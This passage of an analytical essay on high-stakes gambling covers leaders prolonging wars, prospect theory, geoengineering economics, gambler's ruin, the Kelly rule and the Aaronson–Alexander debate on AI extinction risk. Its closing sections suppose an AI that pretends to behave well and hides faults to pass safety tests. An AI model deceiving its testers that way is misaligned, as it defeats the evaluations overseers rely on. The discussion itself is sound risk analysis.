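All these accounts of war assume that leaders who concede suffer for it, but some clearly have not. Gamal Abdel Nasser offered to resign after Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, and crowds demanded that he stay. Saddam Hussein accepted humiliating terms in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

The risk depends partly on who started the war. *Solving the Decider's Dilemma* (Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) builds on Sarah Croco's argument that the public punishes leaders mainly for losing wars they began. In data on 271 cases of a country at war between 1849 and 2003, about 25% of the wars under leaders responsible for them were still going after two years, compared with about 15% of those under other leaders. This comparison does not adjust for differences between the wars, but it is consistent with the idea that a new leader can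 blame the old one and make peace.

A leader may also be able to blame a subordinate. Quiroz Flores and colleagues found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when the losing side replaced its foreign minister. They take this as a sign that leaders use ministers as scapegoats and so do not have to fight on to save themselves. Their statistical method allows for the possibility that the course of a war also affects when ministers leave. However, they did not test whether the leaders then kept their jobs, so that part of the argument is still unproven.

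Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders are more willing to make concessions when the outcome of a war has less effect on whether they stay in office and when losing office is less dangerous. They find that a democratic leader's time in office depends relatively little on how a war ends. If this is right, the problem Downs and Rocke describe is less serious in democracies than their model suggests, and offering defeated rulers a safe retirement might shorten some wars elsewhere. But it would also make starting a war less dangerous for those rulers, which is the same drawback as forgiving any leader who settles.

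### Gambling because a loss hurts

Psychologists can explain such gambles without limited liability or a threatened leader. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked 95 people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble is worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. Prospect theory explains this with a value curve that measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what a person has now or feels entitled to. The curve is concave for gains and convex for losses because each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before.

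This curve looks like the S-curve in Goemans and Fey's model, but it bends for a different reason. Their leader gambles because a slightly better result would save his job, whereas the people in the experiment had no job at stake and no threshold to reach. Prospect theory describes what people tend to do without claiming that they are right to do it. Treating the 3,000 as already gone moves the reference point and can change the choice, and most people would not want decisions about war to depend on where the reference point is set.

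Ransom (2018), in *Gambling on War*, uses prospect theory to explain why European leaders kept choosing risky offensives in the First World War. The theory fits the pattern of doubling down after failures and can explain gambles by people whose own positions were safe. Goemans and Fey point out a weakness, which is that scholars have trouble saying in advance what a leader's reference point is. If they choose it after seeing what he did, almost any gamble can count as an attempt to avoid a loss. Myerson's example is Helmuth von Moltke, Germany's chief of staff in 1914, whose uncle of the same name had defeated France in 1870–71. Moltke had reached the top of his profession, but he still had something to prove compared with his uncle. Concern for his reputation could have led him to take too much risk, whereas it seems to lead hockey coaches to take too little.

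Either account could explain why leaders who started a war fight it for longer, since these leaders have more to fear from the public but may also feel the loss more keenly. The thrifts give a cleaner comparison because managers of mutuals and of shareholder-owned thrifts faced the same rise in interest rates and the same kind of losses. If losses alone had made people gamble, both groups should have gambled to about the same degree. Esty found that the shareholder-owned thrifts took more risk, which is better explained by who would have kept the winnings.

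## Cooling the planet with stratospheric particles

People often describe artificial cooling of the planet as a desperate gamble, but its supporters say it could narrow the range of outcomes by ruling out the hottest futures. Whether they are right depends on which outcomes one counts.

The best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would put tiny reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 10 to 18 kilometers up. In the usual proposal, aircraft release sulfur dioxide, which turns into sulfate droplets that reflect some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about 0.5°C for more than a year after it erupted in 1991. Artificial cooling would begin within months and fade within a year or two of the last flight, as the particles fell out of the stratosphere.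 Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the flights would have to continue as long as its level stayed high.

Sulfur can damage the ozone layer and cause acid rain. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, wants to use silica or silica-coated calcium carbonate instead. Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026) reports the company's estimate that a million tonnes a year would cool the planet by about half a degree and cost about $10 billion. La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global* adds that the company has tested its particles only in the laboratory. David Keith of the University of Chicago, who favors taking the technology seriously, says that Stardust greatly exaggerates its confidence that its particles are safer than sulfur.

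### The default is uncertain as well as bad

The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would warm the world by about 2.8°C this century, or by 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept all their pledges. In September 2026 it warned that warming would pass 1.5°C within a few years (Mathur, 2026, *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*).

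Much of the uncertainty is about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles and stays at that level. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C. Its 2021 assessment kept the best estimate, narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, and gave 2 to 5°C as very likely, which means a probability of at least 90%.

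Each extra degree of warming probably does more harm than the last. Wagner and Zeckhauser, in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, conclude that uncertainty about climate sensitivity therefore makes climate change much more harmful on average. If harm grows with the square of warming, a certain 3°C does 9 units of harm, while an even chance of 1°C or 5°C does 13 on average. So although the default is bad, it is a reason to pay for a narrower range of outcomes rather than seek a wider one, just as people pay for fire insurance.

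### Fat tails

How much to pay depends on the chance of extreme warming. A probability distribution has a thin tail if the chance of a result falls at least exponentially as the result gets more extreme, as on a bell curve, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) illustrates the difference with weight, which has a thin tail, and wealth, which has a fat one. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined.

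*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two probability distributions for climate sensitivity. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Chance with a fat tail | Chance with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | less than one in a million |
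| 12°C | 0.8% | about one in three billion |

The curves agree where scientists have the most evidence, but there is almost no evidence for the range where they differ enormously. The IPCC's newer range suggests that both curves are too pessimistic at 6°C, but it doesn't establish the shape of the tail above that temperature.

### The dismal theorem

Suppose damage comes in levels, each half as likely as the one before. If each level is 1.5 times as harmful as the last, the more extreme levels add less and less to the average harm, which is finite. If each is three times as harmful, every level adds more than the one before, and the average is infinite. A decision based on average harm then depends entirely on the most extreme and least understood outcomes.

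The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate policy may be in this position. His proof, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), concerns future consumption C, measured after climate damage and as a multiple of today's consumption. He assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. The argument has four steps.

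1. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is known. The chance of a huge loss falls so fast that the average value of an extra unit is finite.
2. Nobody knows the standard deviation, so researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of observations.
3. They must therefore average over many possible bell curves, some of them very wide. The result is a different curve, Student's t, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. Far out in that tail, doubling the size of the loss (on the logarithmic scale) divides its probability by a roughly fixed number.
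4. The same doubling squares the value of an extra unit of consumption. Squaring eventually beats division by any fixed number, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite.

More observations make the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make the average finite. Taken literally, the result means that people today should give up almost everything to provide a little more for the future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He set a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization ends, and tied it to how much people would pay to avoid that. The average is then finite, but it grows without limit as the value placed on civilization rises, which is the formal version of what he called the dismal theorem.

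Putting a limit on harm does not by itself give a usable answer. Weitzman calculates that if η = 2 and avoiding catastrophe is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, it makes sense to pay about 83% of consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of it. The same formula gives 33% if that value is 100 times a year's consumption, roughly the usual value of one life, and 98% if it is 10,000 times.

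### What survives the objections

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gives the example of spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid. Under Weitzman's value curve, which has no minimum, the expense would be justified however small the chance of impact, even one in a number with a million zeros. People don't behave like this, and it's hard to see why they should.

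Nordhaus also tried to measure the tail, using ten-year declines in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. In such data, the chance that output falls below a fraction c of its starting level is roughly proportional to c^k, and a smaller k means a fatter tail. He estimated k at about 4.2 for all declines of more than about 15% and concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

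That conclusion is less secure for the worst cases. The average value of an extra unit is finite only if η is less than k. (Nordhaus's limit is one higher, but his formula uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the k he measured.) Economists often set η at 2 or 3, and for declines of more than 70% his estimate of k drops to about 2.4, with a large margin of error. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, whereas a global disaster would leave nobody outside to help.

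Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tail may be fat but caps the value of an extra unit of consumption. His example uses two probability distributions for warming by the end of the century, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. Warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, so 10°C cuts it by 91%. The table applies his formulas with η = 2, with the value of an extra unit no longer rising beyond different temperatures. A value of 1 corresponds to no warming.

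| Value stops rising at | Average value with a fat tail | Average value with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| 10°C | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 15°C | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 30°C | 27.6 | 13.0 |
| Never | infinite | 13.0 |

Pindyck is right that a ceiling on warming makes the result finite, and that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. But with a fat tail, the result triples as the ceiling rises from 6°C to 30°C, and nobody has evidence about where to set it. So Weitzman is still right in practice that an analysis of the most likely outcomes can miss much of the expected harm.

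Nordhaus also objects that the theorem does not include any policies, and this objection matters more for aerosols. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their enormous harm would be irrelevant to deciding what to do. We should credit a policy only for the part of the tail it removes, and count any tail it adds against it. Weitzman largely agreed. He thought stratospheric particles might quickly "slim down the bad fat tail" in an emergency, but warned of largely unknown side effects and asked how fat geoengineering's own tails might be.

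### Narrower for temperature, wider for other things

Suppose that without particles the world will warm by 2°C, 3°C or 5°C, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The average is 3.25°C and the standard deviation is about 1.1°C. Now suppose that governments adjust the flights each year to hold warming at 1.5°C, but there is a 5% chance that the program collapses and the full warming returns. The average falls to about 1.6°C and the standard deviation to less than 0.5°C. Using the particles is therefore the low-variance option for final temperature, and it also has the better average.

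Cooling the planet with stratospheric particles is the high-variance option when measured by the speed of warming. Without particles, the world would probably keep warming at close to its current rate of roughly a quarter of a degree per decade in most cases. With them it would usually not warm at all, but after a collapse it could warm by 0.5°C, 1.5°C or 3.5°C, mostly within about a decade.

Rainfall is another source of spread in outcomes. Sunlight drives evaporation, so if particles cancel all the warming from carbon dioxide, average rainfall tends to fall below its original level. GSMinfo's *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю* reports climate simulations in which parts of sub-Saharan Africa could get less rain and some tropical storms in the Atlantic could become stronger. A farmer in those parts of Africa could face a wider range of harvests even as the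 range of global temperatures narrowed. In September 2026, Zarakas, Chay and colleagues released detailed local versions of these simulations in *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* so that other researchers can study such effects.

A program to release the particles could also cause conflict. GSMinfo describes a negotiation exercise at Queen Mary University of London in which scientists, military staff and former officials played governments, companies and campaign groups. The American and Chinese teams refused rules that might limit their own research, and they left the talks convinced of some false suspicions about each other's secret programs. News of climate disasters hardly changed anyone's position, and the exercise ended without an agreement. One role-play can't show how likely such a crisis is, but it illustrates how a program could cause one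 even if the particles had no physical side effects.

### If the flights stopped

If particle injections stopped suddenly, the planet would warm rapidly, an effect researchers call "termination shock". La Capital quotes the Oxford physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert, who expects it to be catastrophic and to unfold within a few years. The size of the shock depends on how much warming the particles had been offsetting. A sudden stop would be hard to notice if they had cooled the planet by 0.2°C, but disastrous if they had cooled it by 3°C.

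In a 2018 paper, Trisos and colleagues simulated a program that began in 2020 and stopped abruptly in 2070. They calculated how fast plants and animals would have to move to stay at the same temperature. After the stop, the global median speed was more than 10 kilometers a year, too fast for many species.

Parker and Irvine argued in the same year that such a stop is less likely than it seems. Governments would have months to restart the flights before most of the warming returned, and several countries could keep spare aircraft ready at modest cost. A country that wanted to end the program could wind it down over decades. However, a nuclear war or severe pandemic that had already crippled several major powers is the event most likely to ground every fleet, and the warming would then hit the people least able to cope with it. Neither paper estimates the probability of an interruption, and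 no past program exists from which to estimate one.

### Lives saved and lost

The most direct way to compare benefits and harms is to count deaths. In a 2024 paper, Harding, Vecchi, Yang and Keith combined two climate models with data on how deaths vary with temperature. They estimated that cooling the world by 1°C in 2080, from 2.5°C above preindustrial levels, would prevent about 400,000 deaths a year, with a 90% interval from 1.2 million extra deaths to 2.7 million fewer. Hotter, poorer regions would have fewer deaths, while some cooler, richer ones would have more deaths from cold.

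However, Eastham and colleagues estimated in 2018 that using sulfate to cool the world by 1°C in 2040 would cause about 26,000 early deaths a year through air pollution and changes in ultraviolet light. Their 95% interval ran from 30,000 fewer deaths to 79,000 more. On the central estimates, cooling would prevent about fifteen times as many deaths as it would cause.

This argument depends on the average outcome being better, not on the spread of outcomes. Keith used similar reasoning when he told a New York meeting that the harms look small compared with the benefits and that 25 years of research had found no "showstoppers", according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). He limited the claim to small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres.

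But neither estimate includes interruption, war or failed harvests. The central estimates give a net saving of about 374,000 lives a year. If the chance of an interruption were 1% each year, an interruption that killed about 37 million people would cancel that gain on average. If the chance were 0.1%, it would have to kill about 370 million. So the average result depends on the likelihood and death toll of rare disasters, which nobody has measured, much as Weitzman said of warming itself.

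### The free driver

Cutting emissions has a free-rider problem, because each country would like others to bear the cost. Stratospheric particles have the reverse problem, which Weitzman called the free driver. One country could afford to cool the whole planet, and the others could not easily cancel the effect. Each country would add particles until cooling reached the level it wanted. Countries that wanted less cooling could only stop adding particles, so the country that wanted the most would set the level for everyone.

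Suppose five countries want 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.5°C of cooling, and each country's loss is the square of the difference between the actual cooling and the amount it wants. The best level for the group is the average, 0.6°C, where the losses add up to 1.28. The free driver, the country that wants the most cooling, chooses 1.5°C, which raises total losses to 5.33. With no cooling, total losses would be 3.08, so the group would be better off if the technology did not exist. This happens even if every country judges its own interests correctly, so it differs from cases in which an actor moves alone because of an error in judgment. Weitzman proposed a vote in which a large majority would have to approve any increase in cooling.

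In practice, a free driver would have to be rich and persistent. A single flight has no lasting effect, and a fleet operating for decades would be visible and vulnerable to sanctions or attack. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the planet's temperature. A major power, or a group of hot countries with enough aircraft, is a more realistic concern. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) writes that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage.

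### Research, readiness or a ban

The best argument for research is that governments may one day face an emergency and want to use the particles anyway. Reflective, an organization that promotes this research, divides the work into phases in its *SAI Research Roadmap*. The phases before any deliberate cooling would cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion, well below Stardust's estimate for one year of operation. Done one after another, they would take 10 to 22 years, so it would be too late to start them once an emergency arrived. Reflective estimates that the last of these phases would reduce uncertainty about how well the particles cool by about 66%, but this figure does not cover uncertainty about rainfall or politics.

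Opponents answer that some of the most important uncertainties can't be removed in advance. Pierrehumbert told CNN that small tests do not reveal how the whole planet would respond. Research also creates companies and experts with a stake in deployment, and the prospect of a cheap remedy could weaken efforts to cut emissions. In 2022 Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement, under which countries would refuse to deploy the technology, test it outdoors, fund its development or grant patents on it. They proposed it mainly because they thought no existing institution could control the technology fairly. African environment ministers have since supported a non-use agreement.

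The case for banning deployment is stronger than the case for banning research. Cooling that hides a lot of warming is hard to reverse safely, unlike a computer model or a small release. A research ban would also bind mainly the countries willing to sign it, leaving them knowing less about the particles if someone else used them. Still, opponents of research have a good argument about private companies, whose investors profit only if the research leads to sales. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that Stardust has raised $75 million and hopes to sell to governments. Stardust's six technical papers were still awaiting peer review in September 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Start-up chce ochłodzić Ziemię*.

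Experiments have so far been tiny. Harvard researchers abandoned a planned stratospheric test, SCoPEx, in 2024 after years of opposition. The American company Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons carrying sulfur dioxide, but says it had released only about 0.1 tonnes into the stratosphere by spring 2025. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £57 million in 2025, some of it for small outdoor experiments.

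Regulation is also weak. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which do not include the United States, asked countries to avoid large-scale geoengineering, but the decision is not binding. Talks on a United Nations resolution failed in 2024. Tennessee and Florida have passed their own bans. Mathur reports that UNEP, in its latest assessment, found no global system for governing the technology and judged that current evidence does not support using it.

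By October 2026 the European Union had opened a €35 million tender for research on detecting such interventions and tracing their source. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) proposes using engineered particles to develop the measurements that any decision would require. Countries would need better detection both to catch violations of a ban they had signed and to tell whether particles they had released were working.

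## One bet or many: casino play and bets with a whole civilisation

How much someone should stake can depend on how many times they have to bet. Governments that cooled the planet with particles, for example, would have to renew the bet every year. The effect of repeated betting is clearest in casino games.

Suppose a gambler has $100, needs $200 by morning and can only play roulette. She bets on red, which doubles her stake if it wins. An American wheel has 38 pockets and 18 of them are red, so she wins each bet about 47% of the time. If she stakes the whole $100 on one spin, she has a 47% chance of getting the $200. If she bets $1 at a time until she has either $200 or nothing, her chance is about 0.003%.

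### Gambler's ruin

To see where the second figure comes from, write w(n) for her chance of reaching a target of T dollars when she has n dollars and bets $1 at a time. She wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q. After the next bet she will have one dollar more or one dollar less, so

w(n) = p × w(n + 1) + q × w(n − 1)

Because p and q add up to 1, this can be rearranged as

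w(n + 1) − w(n) = r × (w(n) − w(n − 1)), where r = q/p

Each extra dollar therefore adds r times as much to her chance as the dollar before it. Adding up the first n dollars gives w(n) = w(1) × (r^n − 1)/(r − 1). A gambler with T dollars has already succeeded, so w(T) = 1. This fixes the value of w(1) and gives the gambler's-ruin formula:

w(n) = (r^n − 1)/(r^T − 1)

In a fair game r is 1, and the chance is n/T. In roulette r is 20/18, and with n = 100 and T = 200 the formula gives 1 in 37,650. Starting with more money barely improves the chance. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer show in *Gambler’s Ruin* that someone betting $1 at a time on red has less than a 1 in 37,000 chance of getting $100 ahead, even if she starts with $5 billion.

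Small bets fail because the gambler stakes more money in total, and each dollar staked on red loses about five cents on average. With a single $100 bet, she loses $5.26 on average. If she bets $1 at a time, she plays about 1,900 spins before the game ends and loses almost all of her $100 on average. Either way, she finishes with $200 or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final fortune divided by $200. For the single bet, that is $94.74/$200, or 47%.

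The table gives her chance of turning $100 into $200 for different bet sizes. In the last column the odds are reversed, so she has a 20 in 38 chance of winning each bet.

| Size of each bet | Roulette (18/38) | Fair coin | Odds reversed (20/38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.003% | 50% | 99.997% |
| $10 | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| $50 | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| $100 | 47% | 50% | 53% |

### Bold play

In 1965 Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how to play such games. *How to Gamble If You Must*, by Dubins, Savage and Sudderth, gives the example of someone who has $1,000 and desperately needs $10,000 by dawn. Their answer is bold play, which means always staking everything you have or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. This gambler would stake $1,000, then $2,000, then $4,000, as long as she kept winning. After three wins she would have $8,000, and would stake only the $2,000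 she still needed.

Bold play on red gives her about an 8.2% chance of reaching $10,000, compared with 10% in a fair game. With $1 bets, her chance would be less than 1 in 10^400.

Dubins and Savage proved that no other strategy gives a better chance if the bets are independent, the odds are equally unfavorable each time, and the gambler can stake any amount she has. She must also care only about reaching the target, so that finishing with $9,999 is as bad as finishing with nothing.

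Bold play is usually not the only best strategy. A gambler who has $125 and needs $200 would stake $75 under bold play. She could instead stake $25, then play on from $150 or $100. Either first stake gives her a 59% chance of reaching $200. Siegrist's tutorial *How to Gamble If You Must*, named after the book, shows that infinitely many strategies are as good as bold play.

If the casino limits the size of bets, bold play up to the limit is still best when the limit equals the target divided by a whole number, such as a half or a third of the target. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that it is not necessarily best for some limits in between. Chen's *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* cites a proof that bold play remains best for unfavorable even-money bets when inflation keeps raising the target.

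If a casino offered longer odds, the gambler could do better than with bold play. She could place small stakes on very unlikely results, each with a prize just large enough to take her to the target. If the casino still kept five cents of each dollar staked, her chance of turning $100 into $200 could rise from 47.4% to almost 48.1%. She would often win before staking much, and so lose less to the casino on average. Dubins and colleagues trace this idea to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who recommended bets with a large variance relative to their expected loss. Skinner's rule for basketball underdogs similarly compares the extra spread with the extra deficit.

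Siegrist shows that when the odds favor the gambler, she should instead make the smallest possible bets, and that without a minimum bet she can bring her chance of success as close to 100% as she likes. Over many small bets, her advantage is more likely to outweigh bad luck. In *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities*, two players bet against each other. When the disadvantaged player plays boldly and the favored one timidly, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

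Often a gambler doesn't know which side the odds favor. In *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974) found strategies that are nearly optimal whatever the odds are. This makes sense if she can bet as little as she likes, because a long run of tiny bets would reveal the odds at almost no cost.

### Playing on without a target

A gambler who never stops making $1 bets at unfavorable odds, or even fair ones, is certain to go broke. If the odds favor her, she may be able to play forever, but only if she doesn't stake too much at once.

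Suppose she wins an even-money bet 75% of the time and stakes the same fraction f of her wealth in each round. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds she wins about three quarters of her bets, so her typical growth per round is

G(f) = (1 + f)^0.75 × (1 − f)^0.25

This is the geometric mean, which also determined how fast a lineage of plants grew through wet and dry years. The logarithm of G(f) is easier to maximize:

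log G(f) = 0.75 × log(1 + f) + 0.25 × log(1 − f)

Its slope is 0.75/(1 + f) − 0.25/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 0.5, so she should stake half her wealth in each round. For any even-money bet, the best fraction is p − q, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956.

The table shows what happens to a gambler who starts with $1,000 and plays ten rounds at these odds.

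| Share staked each round | Average result | Median result | Chance of finishing with less than $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,629 | $1,736 | 8% |
| 50% (Kelly) | $9,313 | $6,407 | 22% |
| 90% | $41,085 | $1,698 | 47% |
| 100% | $57,665 | $0 | 94% |

Staking everything gives her the highest average wealth because she has a 6% chance of winning all ten rounds and finishing with $1,024,000. The other 94% of the time, she loses everything. Staking 90% always leaves her with some money, but her wealth typically shrinks by about 9% a round in the long run, even though the average grows by 45% a round.

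If she follows the Kelly rule and reinvests her winnings over many rounds, as the rule assumes, she will almost certainly end up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction. *A resource theory of gambling* (Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim, 2025) describes a long dispute about what this proves. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the rule is right only for people who value the logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli's gambler did, and that people differ in how much risk they will take.

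Samuelson's objection is right about any individual's choice. Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything in every round, because she would accept a 94% chance of ruin for a large enough prize. Someone with the more cautious utility curve that Weitzman and Pindyck used (η = 2) should stake about 27%. Arcos and colleagues show that, when the number of rounds is limited, such preferences correspond to different trade-offs between the size of a return and the chance of getting it.

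The rule can also fail badly if there is only one round. A gambler who has $1,000 and needs $2,000 after a single bet has a 75% chance of getting it if she stakes everything, but no chance if she stakes half.

### Nuclear power and artificial intelligence

In February 2023 two American bloggers used these or similar ideas to discuss whether people should build powerful AI. One was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His post *Should GPT exist?* compared people who want to stop AI with those who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. The campaigners were certain that they were saving the world, but in his view they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuels, and so helped cause climate change.

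Aaronson added that the story might change again if global warming turned out to prevent an ice age. His main point was that people are bad at predicting a technology's effects, so he distrusts detailed forecasts of both AI utopia and AI catastrophe. He also said he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

Scott Alexander replied in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agreed about nuclear power and thought that excessive caution had done similar harm in medical research and housing. But he gave two reasons for treating AI differently. The first is that most technologies fail in limited and predictable ways, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage.

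His second reason is the Kelly rule. Using the 75% coin from the table, he argued that even someone with an excellent bet should not stake everything on it. Science and technology have been excellent bets overall, and society mostly recovered from bad losses such as leaded gasoline and thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused birth defects. But when humanity develops a technology that could kill everyone, it stakes the whole bankroll. If it tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, it will probably end up much better off despite some accidents. If it tries ten like AI with the same odds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

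The important difference is whether a loss is recoverable, meaning that the player can keep playing after it. Suppose each of ten technologies has an even chance of making the world 40% richer or 10% poorer. If five succeed and five fail, the world ends up about three times as rich, and even ten failures leave it with 35% of its original wealth. If each failure instead means extinction, the world survives only if all ten succeed, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A larger prize for success raises the average outcome, as staking everything does in the table, but doesn't change the chance of survival.

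Whether a loss is recoverable also depends on whose loss it is. Society recovered from thalidomide, but the babies who died did not. The gambler stakes only her own money, whereas the developers of a technology that could kill everyone would also stake the lives of people who never agreed to the bet.

### What the Kelly rule adds

Alexander's figure of 1 in 1,024 is ½ to the tenth power, so it does not depend on the Kelly rule or on the value curve. The Kelly rule adds a reason to refuse even when the prize is enormous. If a winning bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the best fraction to stake is p − q/b, where p is the chance of winning and q the chance of losing. With an even chance of winning, this fraction rises toward one half as the prize grows but never reaches it. Near-infinite returns, which one reader of Astral Codex Ten asked about, would therefore not change the argument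 for someone who follows the Kelly rule.

The formula also implies that a gambler with even odds should stake nothing if b is 1. So Alexander's ten ordinary technologies are worth trying only because their benefits are, as he says, larger than their harms.

But the Kelly rule is too strict if we apply it literally to extinction. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no benefit could justify even the smallest chance of losing everything. Weitzman's theorem about climate change has the same problem. Alexander himself doesn't accept this conclusion. He points out that the first vaccination also had some tiny chance of creating a germ that killed everyone, which he puts at one in 100 billion, and he doesn't think people should have refused it. Once we accept tiny risks, we can't use the Kelly rule to decide how large a risk is too large. Whether a risk is acceptable then depends on how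 likely extinction is and how much worse it would be than the alternatives.

The chance of surviving ten such technologies is 0.1% if each has a 50% chance of killing everyone, 35% if each has a 10% chance and 82% if each has a 2% chance. Alexander chose even odds as an illustration, not a forecast. The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

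Another reader objected that opponents of nuclear power probably thought it was just as dangerous. Opponents of AI therefore need evidence that the danger is real this time, which the arithmetic of repeated bets can't provide. Aaronson had already conceded that if AI is likely to wipe out humanity, "then nothing else is relevant", so most of their disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is.

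### Staying away from the table

The gambler keeps her money if she leaves the casino, but a civilization that refuses AI can still be destroyed by something else. Several of Alexander's readers made this objection, and one called refusing AI the real 100% bet. Aaronson put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at well over 2% even before AI, from causes such as nuclear war and climate change. He thought the AI race was at least as likely to save humanity as to destroy it.

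Suppose other dangers have a 10% chance of ending civilisation this century, and AI would halve that chance. Without AI, civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving. If AI adds a 2% risk of its own, the chance of survival rises to about 93%. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival falls to 47.5%. In this example, building AI improves the chance of survival as long as AI's own risk is below about 5%.

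This objection refutes the idea that refusing has no downside, and Alexander partly accepts it. He writes that a world where nobody ever tries to create AI, and humanity dies of something else a century or two later, is "pretty depressing". But the example favours AI because it offers a better average chance of survival, not because a wide spread of outcomes is useful.

A civilization that refuses to build AI now can still build it later, whereas destruction by AI would be permanent. In the example, waiting ten years would expose people to about half a percentage point of extra risk from other dangers. Waiting would improve civilization's chance of survival if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that. Models of continuing extinction risk make this comparison in more detail.

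Another reader pointed out that nobody can make all the other players leave. If one company refuses to build a dangerous AI, another may build it anyway. This makes one company's refusal less useful, but it doesn't make the technology safer. It is a reason to seek an agreement that binds all the players, though the reader thought that would be extremely difficult.

### Betting a little at a time

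Some readers thought the Kelly rule supports AI development because it recommends many small bets over one large one. One reader argued that ChatGPT, the chess program Stockfish and the image generator Stable Diffusion were separate bets. On this view, developers should take larger steps while things go well and smaller steps when things go badly.

This is a good description of how to develop a technology whose failures are recoverable. Countries can build a few nuclear reactors, see what goes wrong and change the next ones. But dividing a risk of extinction into steps doesn't reduce it. Ten steps that each have a 6.7% chance of killing everyone are together as dangerous as one step with a 50% chance. Small steps help only if people can learn from them and stop before the dangerous ones.

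Whether they can learn enough depends on Alexander's first reason for treating AI differently. Suppose a new AI system has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and safe systems always pass a test. If the test catches 90% of dangerous systems, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 9%. If dangerous systems can hide their faults and always pass, the chance stays at 50%. The roulette player can learn the odds of a $100 bet from $1 bets because the wheel behaves the same way for both. A weak AI's good behavior is less informative about a powerful one, which might behave differently or be better at deceiving its testers. Gradual development is still better than a sudden leap, but it makes the bet safe only if the tests detect dangerous faults.

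### A bet that happens once

The figure of 1 in 1,024 applies to ten bets. If humanity creates a powerful AI only once and never faces a similar danger again, an even chance of catastrophe leaves it with a 50% chance of survival. This is still a terrible risk, but a smaller one than the near-certain death that Alexander's example suggests. The long-run case for the Kelly rule also no longer applies, because the rule's advantage builds up only over many rounds.

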